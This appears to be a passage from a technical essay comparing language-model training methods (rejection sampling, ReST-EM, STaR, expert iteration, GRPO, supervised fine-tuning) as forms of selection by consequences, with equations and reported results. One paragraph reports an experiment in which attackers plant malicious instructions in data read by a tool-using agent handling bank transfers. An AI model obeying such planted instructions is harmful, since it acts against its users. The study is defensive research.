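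ReST-EM, the version that Singh and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, scores each output 0 or 1 and has no rising threshold. In each round, the current model writes 32 solutions to every problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 to every programming problem in APPS. The program keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the training set. It then fine-tunes the base model on them, and the fine-tuned model writes the next round's solutions. Unlike ReST, ReST-EM adds no human-written outputs to the training set. If the program picks the ten at random, the limit changes the balance between problems but doesn't change the expected ratio of A to B on any one problem.

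ReST-EM restarts from the base model every round, whereas ReST keeps training the model from the previous round. Each round of ReST-EM still builds on the last, because the new training set comes from the latest model. Animals also start again from a single cell in every generation. In a direct comparison, the two versions did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did clearly better on HumanEval, a different programming test.

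If exact filtering finishes in one round, further rounds are useful because fine-tuning is inexact and all the prompts share one model. A problem that the base model never solves contributes nothing to the first round. Training on other problems may then produce a first success on it, which the second round can reinforce. To check whether the extra rounds merely supplied more data, Singh and colleagues ran a single round with three times as many samples. It reached 40.3 per cent on MATH, compared with 41.0 after the second ordinary round and 41.9 after the third. These results fit the idea that small gains accumulate, but the differences are small, and Singh and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure the variation between them. On APPS, the second round made test results worse while training results went on improving, probably because the model was overfitting a small set of problems.

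The "own variants" test matters for classifying these procedures, but passing it doesn't always give the best model. Using about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each, Singh and colleagues found that a model learned more from correct solutions it had written itself than from human ones. But their smaller model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own. Similarly, LLaMA-7B reached 49.3 per cent on GSM8K when Yuan and colleagues pooled the accepted solutions of four models. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes RFT in which a teacher model, such as GPT-4, generates all the samples. The filter and training code can be identical in that case, but the learner's own behaviour plays no part, so a procedure called "RFT" isn't always selection by consequences for the learner.

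### Expert iteration and the improved target

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the "apprentice", proposes moves quickly. The "expert" is a tree search that explores continuations of the game, using the apprentice's proposals to guide the search. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert analyses them, and a new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the search in the next round.

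The search runs 10,000 simulated games per move and returns more often to moves that have done well. Suppose the apprentice gives some move a probability of 0.1 and the search spends 7,000 of its simulations on it. Anthony and colleagues tried two kinds of training target, and the more successful one would train the apprentice towards a probability of 0.7 for that move. The target doesn't depend on which move the apprentice played or who won that game. This is almost the same as the expert adding beads for the best move whatever MENACE did, so the network's training is instruction.

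The search looks much more like selection. It tries moves, scores them by the results of simulated games, and tries the successful ones more often. If the learner is the network and the search taken together, the whole system plausibly passes all five tests, because the search selects and the network stores the results. The stored results matter a good deal, since a search guided by the trained network won 97 per cent of its games against an unguided one, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent. But the network alone prefers a certain move because it learned to copy the search.

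*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a way of improving a policy by looking several moves ahead, and treats AlphaZero, the chess, Go and shogi program, as a related case. Language-model researchers often use the term more loosely. ReST-EM has the same alternating structure but replaces the tree search with random sampling, so its "expert" is the model plus a verifier. This expert can only recommend responses that the model produced, so this version is selection even if we consider only the network.

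### STaR and the answer given as a hint

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts with GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, and a prompt containing a few worked examples. The model writes a rationale (a chain of thought) and an answer for every question in a training set. The program keeps the rationales that led to correct answers and fine-tunes the original model on them. The new model then attempts all the questions again, and the cycle repeats until performance levels off.

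This basic loop passes the five tests, but it gives selection little variation to act on. STaR takes the most probable token at each step, so it generates only one response per question per round. If its response to "What is 17 × 24?" were of type C, neither A nor B would appear. Ways of reasoning compete mainly across questions, because one that works on many questions supplies more of the training set. Zelikman and colleagues also tried more random sampling, but bad reasoning then led to correct answers more often, and the resulting models were worse.

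The loop stalls when the model can't solve any new questions, because failed attempts give it nothing to imitate. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they call rationalization. For each question the model got wrong, the program puts the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asks the model for a rationale. If the new response reaches that answer, the program deletes the hint and adds the response to the training set, as if the model had solved the question unaided.

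Rationalization brings in instruction, because the hint gives the model the correct answer. It also breaks the formula for ordinary filtering, which multiplies a response's own probability by its score, so a response the model would almost never produce almost never enters the training set. Suppose a solution has probability 0.001 given the question alone and 0.4 given the question and the hint. Rationalization adds it to the training set as readily as if its probability given the question alone were 0.4.

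Zelikman and colleagues suggest viewing rationalization as an off-policy estimate of the same objective, with samples drawn from the model that sees the hint. This solution has probability 0.001 without the hint and 0.4 with it, so a standard off-policy estimate would weight it by 0.001 / 0.4 = 0.0025 to cancel the hint's effect. STaR applies no such weight, so the hint's effect on the samples carries over into the trained model.

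A defender of the selectionist reading could rightly point out that the model still writes every word of the rationale, and that the verifier was using the correct answers anyway. The filter also rejects a rationale that misses the hinted answer, but reaching an answer that is already in the prompt is a weak test of reasoning. In experiments that kept some hints in the training examples, the model once explained that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, then concluded that the answer was "train station", as the hint had said. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers and incorrect reasoning, and ReST-EM leaves it out.

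The benefit of rationalization varied by task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Zelikman and colleagues reached 68.8 per cent without it and 72.5 per cent with it. On GSM8K the figures were 10.1 and 10.7 per cent, but this difference means little because the run that used it had ten extra rounds and drew only 0.5 per cent of its training questions from rationalization. The difference was clearest in addition, where one round with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent. The model also learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without rationalization, it generally did badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. We would expect this staged progress from selection, which can reinforce a longer sum only after the model has got one right.

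The verdicts on the procedures as their inventors ran them are as follows.

| Procedure | Own variants | Dependence | Evaluative feedback | Retention | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Yes, with human solutions added | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ReST | Yes, with human outputs added | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ReST-EM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert iteration, network alone | No | No | No | Only through the search | Yes |
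| Expert iteration, network and search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| STaR without rationalization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| STaR's rationalization step | In part | In part | No | Yes | Yes |

Procedures that filter a model's own samples do well on the contested test of copying, because each accepted text becomes a pattern for later ones. Rationalization clearly fails Campbell's requirement of blind variation, because the correct answer guides the writing of the rationale.

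### Filtering in current training

Filtering is now usually one part of a longer process. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), covers rejection sampling alongside reinforcement learning and other ways of optimizing a model, and describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the newest type of post-training. STaR is now mainly a point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main iterative baseline and notes that STaR often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

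Other recent work builds filtering into reinforcement learning. *ReST-RL* (2025) filters samples by reward and uses selected beginnings of solutions as new starting points. The model then writes new endings, and training reinforces them according to their scores, whereas the older methods trained the model to imitate the accepted text.

A filter also ignores failures, so bad responses lose probability only because others gain it. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, measured the effect of this with Qwen3-8B, a small model acting as an agent with tools for tasks such as making bank transfers. A program checked each action against a written policy while attackers planted malicious instructions in the data the agent read. Before training, 37.2 per cent of the agent's runs on held-out tasks broke the policy. Fine-tuning on successful runs reduced this to 30.8 per cent, and using only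 the successful runs that also obeyed the policy reduced it to 28.8 per cent.

Yu then continued from the filtered model with preference training, which raises the probability of a good run relative to a bad one. Violations fell to 10.3 per cent when the bad examples were runs that broke the policy. The rate stayed at 31.9 per cent when they were failed runs without violations, so the improvement depended on which failures the training made less probable. The stricter filter had achieved little beyond the plain one because most successful runs already obeyed the policy. The experiment was small, with 158 accepted runs in the filtering stage, and the same program chose the training data and judged the final model.

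## Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as a change in the frequency of behaviours

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses every scored response, including the failures that a filter discards. It makes the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable, then samples again from the changed model. This changes the model in many small steps rather than the single large one RFT makes. The equation for these steps is very close to the one biologists use for competing types in a population, but the two differ in a way that affects which correct behaviours survive.

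### The policy gradient

RLVR tries to raise the expected score, which for a single prompt x is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

To improve the weights, the training program needs to know how J changes with each of them. There are two obstacles. The sum runs over every possible response, and the verifier is an ordinary program with no gradient of its own. The REINFORCE algorithm, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids both. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. We can therefore replace ∇π with π ∇log π, which turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own responses:

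∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[ r ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

A program can estimate an average by sampling. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimate for a single response, which is the gradient of the response's log-probability multiplied by its score. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole response as one action. The response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token receives the same score. If a solution goes wrong in its last line, the update also lowers the probability of the correct steps before it.

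We can subtract any number b, called a baseline, from the score without changing the expected gradient, as long as b doesn't depend on the response. This is because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero. Subtracting b makes the gradient estimate less noisy. If b is the average score, the update pushes the probability of a correct response up and that of a wrong one down. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, list several choices of baseline, including the prediction of a second network and the average score of a group of responses.

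### GRPO step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from a group. One round has five steps:

1. Sample a group of G responses to the same prompt, often eight.
2. Score each response with the verifier.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
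4. Change the weights so that the tokens of each response become more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.
5. Sample new groups from the updated policy.

For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the base model answers correctly with probability 0.12. In a very large group, the standard deviation of the rewards would be √(0.12 × 0.88), or about 0.325, so a correct response would have an advantage of +2.71 and a wrong one −0.37. In a group of eight with one correct response, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. With seven correct responses, they are +0.38 and −2.65. The same correct answer is therefore reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rarer in its group.

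If all eight responses are wrong, as in 36 per cent of groups on our prompt, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. The same would be true if all eight were correct. Only 15 per cent of groups contain a response of type B.

The full objective adds two safeguards. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, give it in this form, apart from the sign:

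(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and dividing by it affects how long responses become. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the program sampled it. Training programs often take several steps on one batch, and clipping limits how much those steps can change the probabilities. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a token that had probability 0.50 in a correct response stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.60. In a wrong response, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.40.

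The last term is an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the base model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Su and colleagues apply the penalty by subtracting β log(π_θ / π_ref) from each normalized reward, with β set to 0.01. If the probability of response A had risen from 0.10 to 0.80, the deduction would be 0.01 × ln 8, or about 0.02. Zhu and colleagues observe that developers often make β tiny or drop the penalty in reasoning tasks.

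GRPO passes the five tests for selection by consequences. The model produces its own responses, the advantages depend on what it produced, and each advantage grades a response without specifying a better one. The grades change the probabilities of responses, and the next round starts from the changed policy. The contested test of copying is harder to apply to GRPO than to a filter, because GRPO leaves no file of accepted responses for the model to imitate in later rounds. GRPO fits Baum's idea of recurrence more easily, because reinforcing a successful response makes similar responses more likely.

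### The replicator equation

MENACE's beads and exact filtering both followed the replicator form, at least approximately. In continuous time, the replicator equation is

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward over all types. Dividing both sides by pᵢ shows that a type's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. On our prompt this rate is 0.88 for A and B and −0.12 for C.

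This equation exactly describes the average change under the linear reward-inaction rule, which moves a successful action's probability a fraction α of the way towards 1 and shrinks the others in proportion. A gains 0.90α whenever the model produces A, and loses 0.10α whenever it produces B. The expected change in A is therefore 0.10 × 0.90α − 0.02 × 0.10α = 0.088α, which is α times p(r − r̄). In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin compared a more general learning rule of this kind with biological evolution, and gave conditions under which the learner follows the replicator equation as its steps become very small.

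A language model does not adjust its probabilities directly. It computes a number for each option, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the simplest case, the policy is a table with one adjustable logit for each response. The gradient of the expected reward is then

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, but here it gives the change in a logit rather than a probability. The table below shows the difference for a very small step, per unit of learning rate.

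| Type | Probability | Growth rate under the replicator equation | Change in logit under the plain gradient | Resulting change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | +0.88 | +0.0880 | +0.172 |
| B | 0.02 | +0.88 | +0.0176 | +0.101 |
| C | 0.88 | −0.12 | −0.1056 | −0.022 |

Under the plain gradient, the log-probability of A rises 1.7 times as fast as that of B, although both earn the same reward. A comparison with MENACE helps explain why. If MENACE draws green five times as often as red and both always win, green gains five times as many beads, but it also started with five times as many, so on average their ratio stays the same. A logit behaves like the logarithm of a number of beads, so adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the probability. The model samples A five times as often as B, so A's logit receives five times as many additions.

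In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) identified this extra factor of p and removed it with a one-line change to the algorithm. Each logit then changes by r − r̄, and a policy stored as a table follows the replicator equation. They considered games where the best action changes over time, such as one where a learner wins by matching an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, tails has become rare in the learner's policy, and the factor of p slows its recovery. When Hennes and colleagues added a third action that always loses, the plain gradient's shortfall against the best fixed action grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation stayed constant.

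Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar law for GRPO and described the algorithm as "like a natural selection". They reduce the policy to two types, good and bad. With a perfect verifier and learning rate η, the share p of bad responses changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η p^(3/2) (1 − p)^(3/2)

For our prompt, where p = 0.88, this is −0.034η. At p = 0.5 it is −0.125η, so the model improves between three and four times as fast on a prompt it solves half the time.

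### Imperfect verifiers

The same analysis covers verifiers that make mistakes, as they often do outside simple arithmetic. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3 per cent of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 45.4 per cent of problems in a wider range of subjects. They therefore used language models as verifiers, which extends RLVR to medicine and economics but makes wrong verdicts more likely.

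Rad and colleagues summarise a verifier's accuracy as J (Youden's index, not the expected score), the rate at which it accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If the verifier accepts 90 per cent of good responses and 30 per cent of bad ones, J is 0.6, and in their model good responses still take over, but more slowly. If J is negative, bad responses take over. At J = 0 the score doesn't depend on whether the response was good, so the dependence test fails and only drift remains. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. The model's accuracy rose when J was above about 0 and fell when it was below.

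This result holds only if the verifier's errors fall evenly on all bad responses. A verifier that always accepts one kind of wrong answer gives that kind the same reward as A. By the replicator equation, the wrong answer would spread along with A, however accurate the verifier was on everything else.

### Selection among policies in a real network

The equations so far treat responses as separate entries in a table, but a language model's responses are not stored that way. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, tested whether a real network can behave like a small population of policies. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on two invented characters' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question carried the label A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and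 Bob did the opposite. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65.1 per cent. On the same questions under label B, accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero. The training had mostly changed how often each existing policy appeared. Alice's refusals became more common along with her correct answers, although no refusal was ever rewarded. The experiment is artificial, because the researchers had built the two policies into the model beforehand, but it shows that a network can change in the way the table predicts.

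### Why equally good answers do not stay equally common

The expected score does not distinguish A from B, so any preference between them must come from the update rule or from chance. The small difference in growth rates accumulates over training. If we follow the expected gradient on the table in very small steps until 90 per cent of answers are correct, A has a probability of about 0.87 and B only 0.027, so their ratio has risen from 5:1 to about 33:1. When 99 per cent of answers are correct, B's probability is below 0.01, lower than at the start. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would stay at 5:1 and B would have reached 0.15 at 90 per cent accuracy.

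GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of this process but not its expected path, because on average it treats A and B alike. Self-checks would become slightly more common and then rarer, although the verifier never penalised them.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove the general result for a mixture of fixed policies with softmax weights. Policies with less than the best reward disappear, and among those that share the best reward, the ratio of a more common policy to a rarer one keeps increasing. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO, where the correct type with the highest initial probability eventually gains all the probability. They call this a feature of "GRPO-style replicator dynamics", but the ordinary replicator equation preserves the ratio between equally rewarded types, so the extra factor is what causes one type to displace the others.

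Exact filtering starts in the same direction as the plain gradient but still ends at 5:1, because it keeps training on one set of accepted responses until the model reproduces their proportions. RLVR discards its samples after a few steps and draws new ones, by which time A's lead has grown. The penalty for moving away from the base model counteracts this growth. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), so A and B would keep their original ratio. The penalty is often tiny or absent, so it may have little effect in practice.

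Chance adds to the loss because groups are small. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a given rare kind of correct response. If μ is the probability of any correct response and τ that of the rare kind, the probability for a group of N is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

For type B on our prompt, this gives a risk of 18 per cent for groups of two, 49 per cent for eight, 59 per cent for sixteen and 27 per cent for sixty-four. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes, which developers commonly use, because very small groups usually contain only wrong answers and so change nothing, and very large ones usually contain a B.

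When B is absent from a group, its logit in the table does not change, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within the group. Its probability still changes, because A's logit rises and C's falls by the same amount. B's probability rises while C is more common than A, and falls once A has become more common than C. The total probability of correct answers can therefore rise while the rarer correct answers decline. Plyusov and colleagues prove a similar result for a closely related update. They also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a few correct actions.

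They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the model's accuracy with a single attempt, and pass@256 is the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

| Model | Group size | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
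| GRPO | 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

Pass@1 improved as group size increased, but pass@256 was lowest at a group size of eight. Correct solutions that were rare in the base model also lost the most probability at that size. This pattern roughly matches the calculation, although Plyusov and colleagues do not claim that the calculation predicts which group size will be worst for a real model.

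F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct responses. With γ at 0.5, a group with one correct response out of eight keeps 94 per cent of its effect, and a group with seven keeps 35 per cent. This raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3. But lowering the learning rate alone by a comparable amount raised it to 69.2, so most of the benefit may have come from smaller changes to the model.

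A fall in pass@256 does not prove that a model has lost alternative solutions to the same problem. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model on mazes with only one accepted path each, and pass@k could fall there too. Comparing solutions to the same problem gives more direct evidence. At a group size of eight, F-GRPO's solutions differed more from one another than plain GRPO's on all six sets.

### The Price equation

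The biologist George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides any change in an average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first part is the selection term, familiar from the covariance account of reinforcement. The second is the transmission term, which covers differences between individuals and their descendants.

To apply the equation to self-checking under exact filtering, let z be 1 for a response that contains a check and 0 for any other, and let w be the verifier's score. The average of z is 0.02 and the average of w is 0.12. Only type B has both, so the average of their product is also 0.02. The selection term is

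(0.02 − 0.12 × 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.0176 / 0.12 ≈ 0.147

This accounts for the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.167, because exact filtering reproduces each accepted response perfectly and the transmission term is zero.

The covariance, 0.0176, is also the change in B's logit under the plain gradient. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance with reward is p(r − r̄). It is positive here because type B does better than the average response, and most responses are wrong. The covariance is zero among correct responses alone, so the selection term is not evidence that the check itself increased the reward.

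Real training does not reproduce responses perfectly. Suppose a tenth of the descendants of type B lose their check. The transmission term is then 0.02 × (−0.1) / 0.12, or about −0.017, and the frequency of self-checking ends at 0.15. If one in twenty descendants of type A instead gained a check, the term would be 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.12, or about +0.042. Self-checking would then reach 0.21, but part of the increase would not come from a difference in reward. Such changes are likely in a network that uses the same weights for many prompts.

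The Price equation holds for any change, so fitting it to a training run cannot show that selection took place. If we defined w as the factor by which each response's probability grew, even pure drift would appear in the selection term. If we instead define w by the verifier's score, the selection term includes only the change that differences in reward can explain.

### Training only on wrong answers

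Some changes in frequency need no reward for success. Zhu and colleagues divided RLVR into two parts and trained models with each separately. One part raises the probability of correct responses, and the other, which they call "negative sample reinforcement", lowers the probability of wrong ones. Skinner would have called the latter punishment, since negative reinforcement in his vocabulary means strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant.

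Zhu and colleagues trained the models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight responses to each problem in a batch. They tested the models on separate MATH problems and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were as follows.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
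| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training only on wrong responses raised pass@1 on MATH almost to GRPO's level and left pass@256 unchanged, whereas training only on correct responses lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME figures for pass@256 are weaker evidence because AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on wrong responses scored 94.0 per cent on MATH, compared with 93.9 for GRPO, and training on correct responses brought no improvement.

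Zhu and colleagues explain the result through the gradient. When an update lowers the logit of a token in a wrong response, it raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Probability therefore moves mainly to alternatives that were already likely. Tokens with probability close to 1, such as those required by grammar, hardly change, because the update contains the factor π(1 − π), where π is the token's probability. This factor is 0.25 when π is 0.5 and about 0.01 when π is 0.99.

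This cannot be the whole difference between the two kinds of training. Rewards of 0 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones differ from rewards of 1 and 0 only by a constant, which does not change the expected gradient. If the policy were a table of response probabilities and samples were unlimited, reinforcing correct responses would therefore have the same effect as penalising wrong ones. Similarly, a breeder can change a herd by breeding more from the best animals or by culling the worst.

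The two kinds of training have different effects when samples are limited. Suppose the model now answers our prompt correctly every time, with A at 5/6 and B at 1/6. Training on wrong responses stops because there are none, but training on correct responses continues to raise the probability of whichever type the program happens to sample. The shares therefore drift as they did under repeated filtering, and the more common type usually replaces the other.

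Measurements by Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, dropped quickly when the model trained only on correct responses and stayed close to the base model's level when it trained only on wrong ones. Entropy under GRPO, which also stops when all scores in a group are equal, was between the two. The experiment did not separate drift from other differences, such as averaging over tokens and taking several steps on each batch. Zhu and colleagues also trained on both correct and wrong responses, giving the correct ones a tenth of the weight. This matched the best pass@1 on MATH, 76.6 per cent, and had a pass@256 of 96.7 per cent.

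Training on wrong responses alone still passes the five tests. The model's own failures become rarer because of their consequences, which makes all its other responses more common. It fits Skinner's account of the operant less well, because no consequence follows a correct answer. It also depends on the model already having good alternatives, because if its second-best guess is also wrong, suppressing the first makes another error more common. Zhu and colleagues recommend weighting failures more heavily only for models that have good alternatives, such as the Qwen models.

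The kind of failure also matters, as it did in Yu's experiment with policy violations. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, which then serve as negative examples. The learner did not produce these errors, so a procedure that relied on them alone would fail the first test.

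## How next-token training differs, and where the difference blurs

Next-token training uses text that already exists, whereas a model that trains only on its own failures still has to produce them. Next-token training therefore seems to fall outside selection by consequences, although some researchers have shown that its update has the form of a reinforcement learning update, and others argue that GRPO is a kind of supervised training. If both groups are right, the two kinds of training may differ only in name.

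### One demonstration of a self-check

Suppose a person writes out a type B solution to "What is 17 × 24?", which reaches 408 and then checks it by division, and we train the base model on it once. In the table with one logit per response, the update raises B's logit by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other logit by that response's own probability:

∂ log π_B / ∂zᵢ = 1[i = B] − pᵢ

The bracket equals 1 for B and 0 for the others. Per unit of learning rate, B's logit changes by +0.98, A's by −0.10 and C's by −0.88. A is a correct answer, but its logit falls because the demonstration is B. A's probability still rises for a while because C's logit falls much further, but continued training on B eventually drives A's probability towards zero.

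Under the plain policy gradient, the logits changed on average by +0.0176 for B, +0.0880 for A and −0.1056 for C. The demonstration moved B's logit about 56 times as far.

When the model happens to sample B and the verifier scores it 1, REINFORCE without a baseline changes the logits by +0.98, −0.10 and −0.88, exactly as the demonstration did. The methods differ over many samples because only about two in a hundred are B. About ten of the others reinforce A, and the rest score 0 and change nothing, whereas a hundred demonstrations of B would all reinforce B.

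Rarity also has opposite effects on the two methods. The less probable a response is, the harder a demonstration pushes on it, because the push is 1 − p. The average push of the policy gradient contains p as a factor, so it almost vanishes for a response that the model hardly ever produces. The table compares the methods on a simpler prompt with one correct response and one wrong one. It shows how long each method needs to raise the correct response's probability to one half, if we follow its average update in very small steps. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

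| Method | Starting from 0.02 | Starting from 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the correct response | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Policy gradient | 28 | 2,508 |
| GRPO with very large groups | 6.9 | 71 |

When the correct response is a hundred times rarer, next-token training takes twice as long and the policy gradient takes almost 90 times as long. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the policy gradient's factor to about ten, but only if the groups are large enough to contain successes. At a probability of 0.0002, only 0.16 per cent of groups of eight contain a success, and the rest don't change the model.

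Selection is thus a slow way to teach a model something it rarely does, so developers need a reason to choose it over writing demonstrations. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) compared several possible reasons and found most support for a gap between generating and verifying, which means that on some problems it is easier to learn to judge a response than to write one. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the policies that a fairly simple judge would rate best, which takes less data than learning from a fixed set of examples. The judges in the paper were preference-trained models rather than verifiers, so the result supports RLVR only by analogy.

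### Next-token training rewritten as reinforcement

An identity in Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, threatens this contrast. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is next-token training on chosen demonstrations. Let y* be the demonstration. The gradient of its log-probability is equal to an average over the model's own responses:

∇log π(y* | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ( 1[y = y*] / π(y | x) ) · ∇log π(y | x)

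Every term on the right is zero except the one for y*, where the two probabilities cancel. The right-hand side is also a policy gradient. Its reward is 1 divided by the probability of the demonstration if the response matches the demonstration, and 0 otherwise.

On our prompt, B would receive a reward of 1 / 0.02 = 50, and A and C would receive nothing. The average reward is 0.02 × 50 = 1. The rule p(r − r̄) then gives 0.02 × 49 = 0.98 for B, −0.10 for A and −0.88 for C, exactly the changes we got from one demonstration. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes supervised fine-tuning as a "degenerate RL setting", in which the model learns only from responses that exactly match the demonstration.

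The identity is correct, but it equates an update with the average result of a sampling process that nobody runs. Consider a demonstration of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5. The model would produce it about 6 times in 10⁶¹ attempts, and each success would earn a reward of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A training program that worked this way would in practice never reach its first success. Next-token training makes the update directly, without sampling a response. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their description "serves solely as a theoretical lens".

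The rewriting also applies too widely to show whether next-token training is selection by consequences. We can always turn an average over one set of responses into a weighted average over another, provided the second set includes everything in the first. The same step would recast training a program to label photographs as reinforcement, or training a pupil to memorise an answer key by gradient descent. If this were enough for selection by consequences, hardly any training would count as instruction.

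The reward in the identity presupposes the right answer, as a common reply points out, but this does not separate the two methods because the verifier in RLVR also stores the right answer, 408. The verifier accepts A, B and every other route to 408 rather than only the demonstration, but this is a difference of degree. Even if someone narrowed a verifier until it accepted a single text, the training would still be selection if the model had to produce that text before anything reinforced it. The division by π matters more, because it cancels the frequency with which the model produces the response. The size of the update then still depends on the model's probabilities, but its target does not depend on anything the model does.

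Wu and colleagues then removed the division. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the probability of the target. If we apply this to whole responses on our prompt, one demonstration of B changes the logits by +0.0196, −0.002 and −0.0176, which are the average changes under reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for B and 0 for anything else. In practice, DFT weights each token separately, so a token to which the model assigns a very low probability has almost no effect.

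They trained several models on 100,000 worked solutions and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy was 21.3 per cent before training, 23.6 after ordinary next-token training and 37.2 after DFT. On the AIME 2024 competition, next-token training lowered the same model's accuracy from 6.7 to 2.5 per cent, while DFT raised it to 8.6. LLaMA-3.2-3B started at an average of 1.2 per cent and reached only 3.2 with next-token training and 4.7 with DFT. Pushing a model hard towards text to which it assigns low probability can evidently damage useful behaviour it already has.

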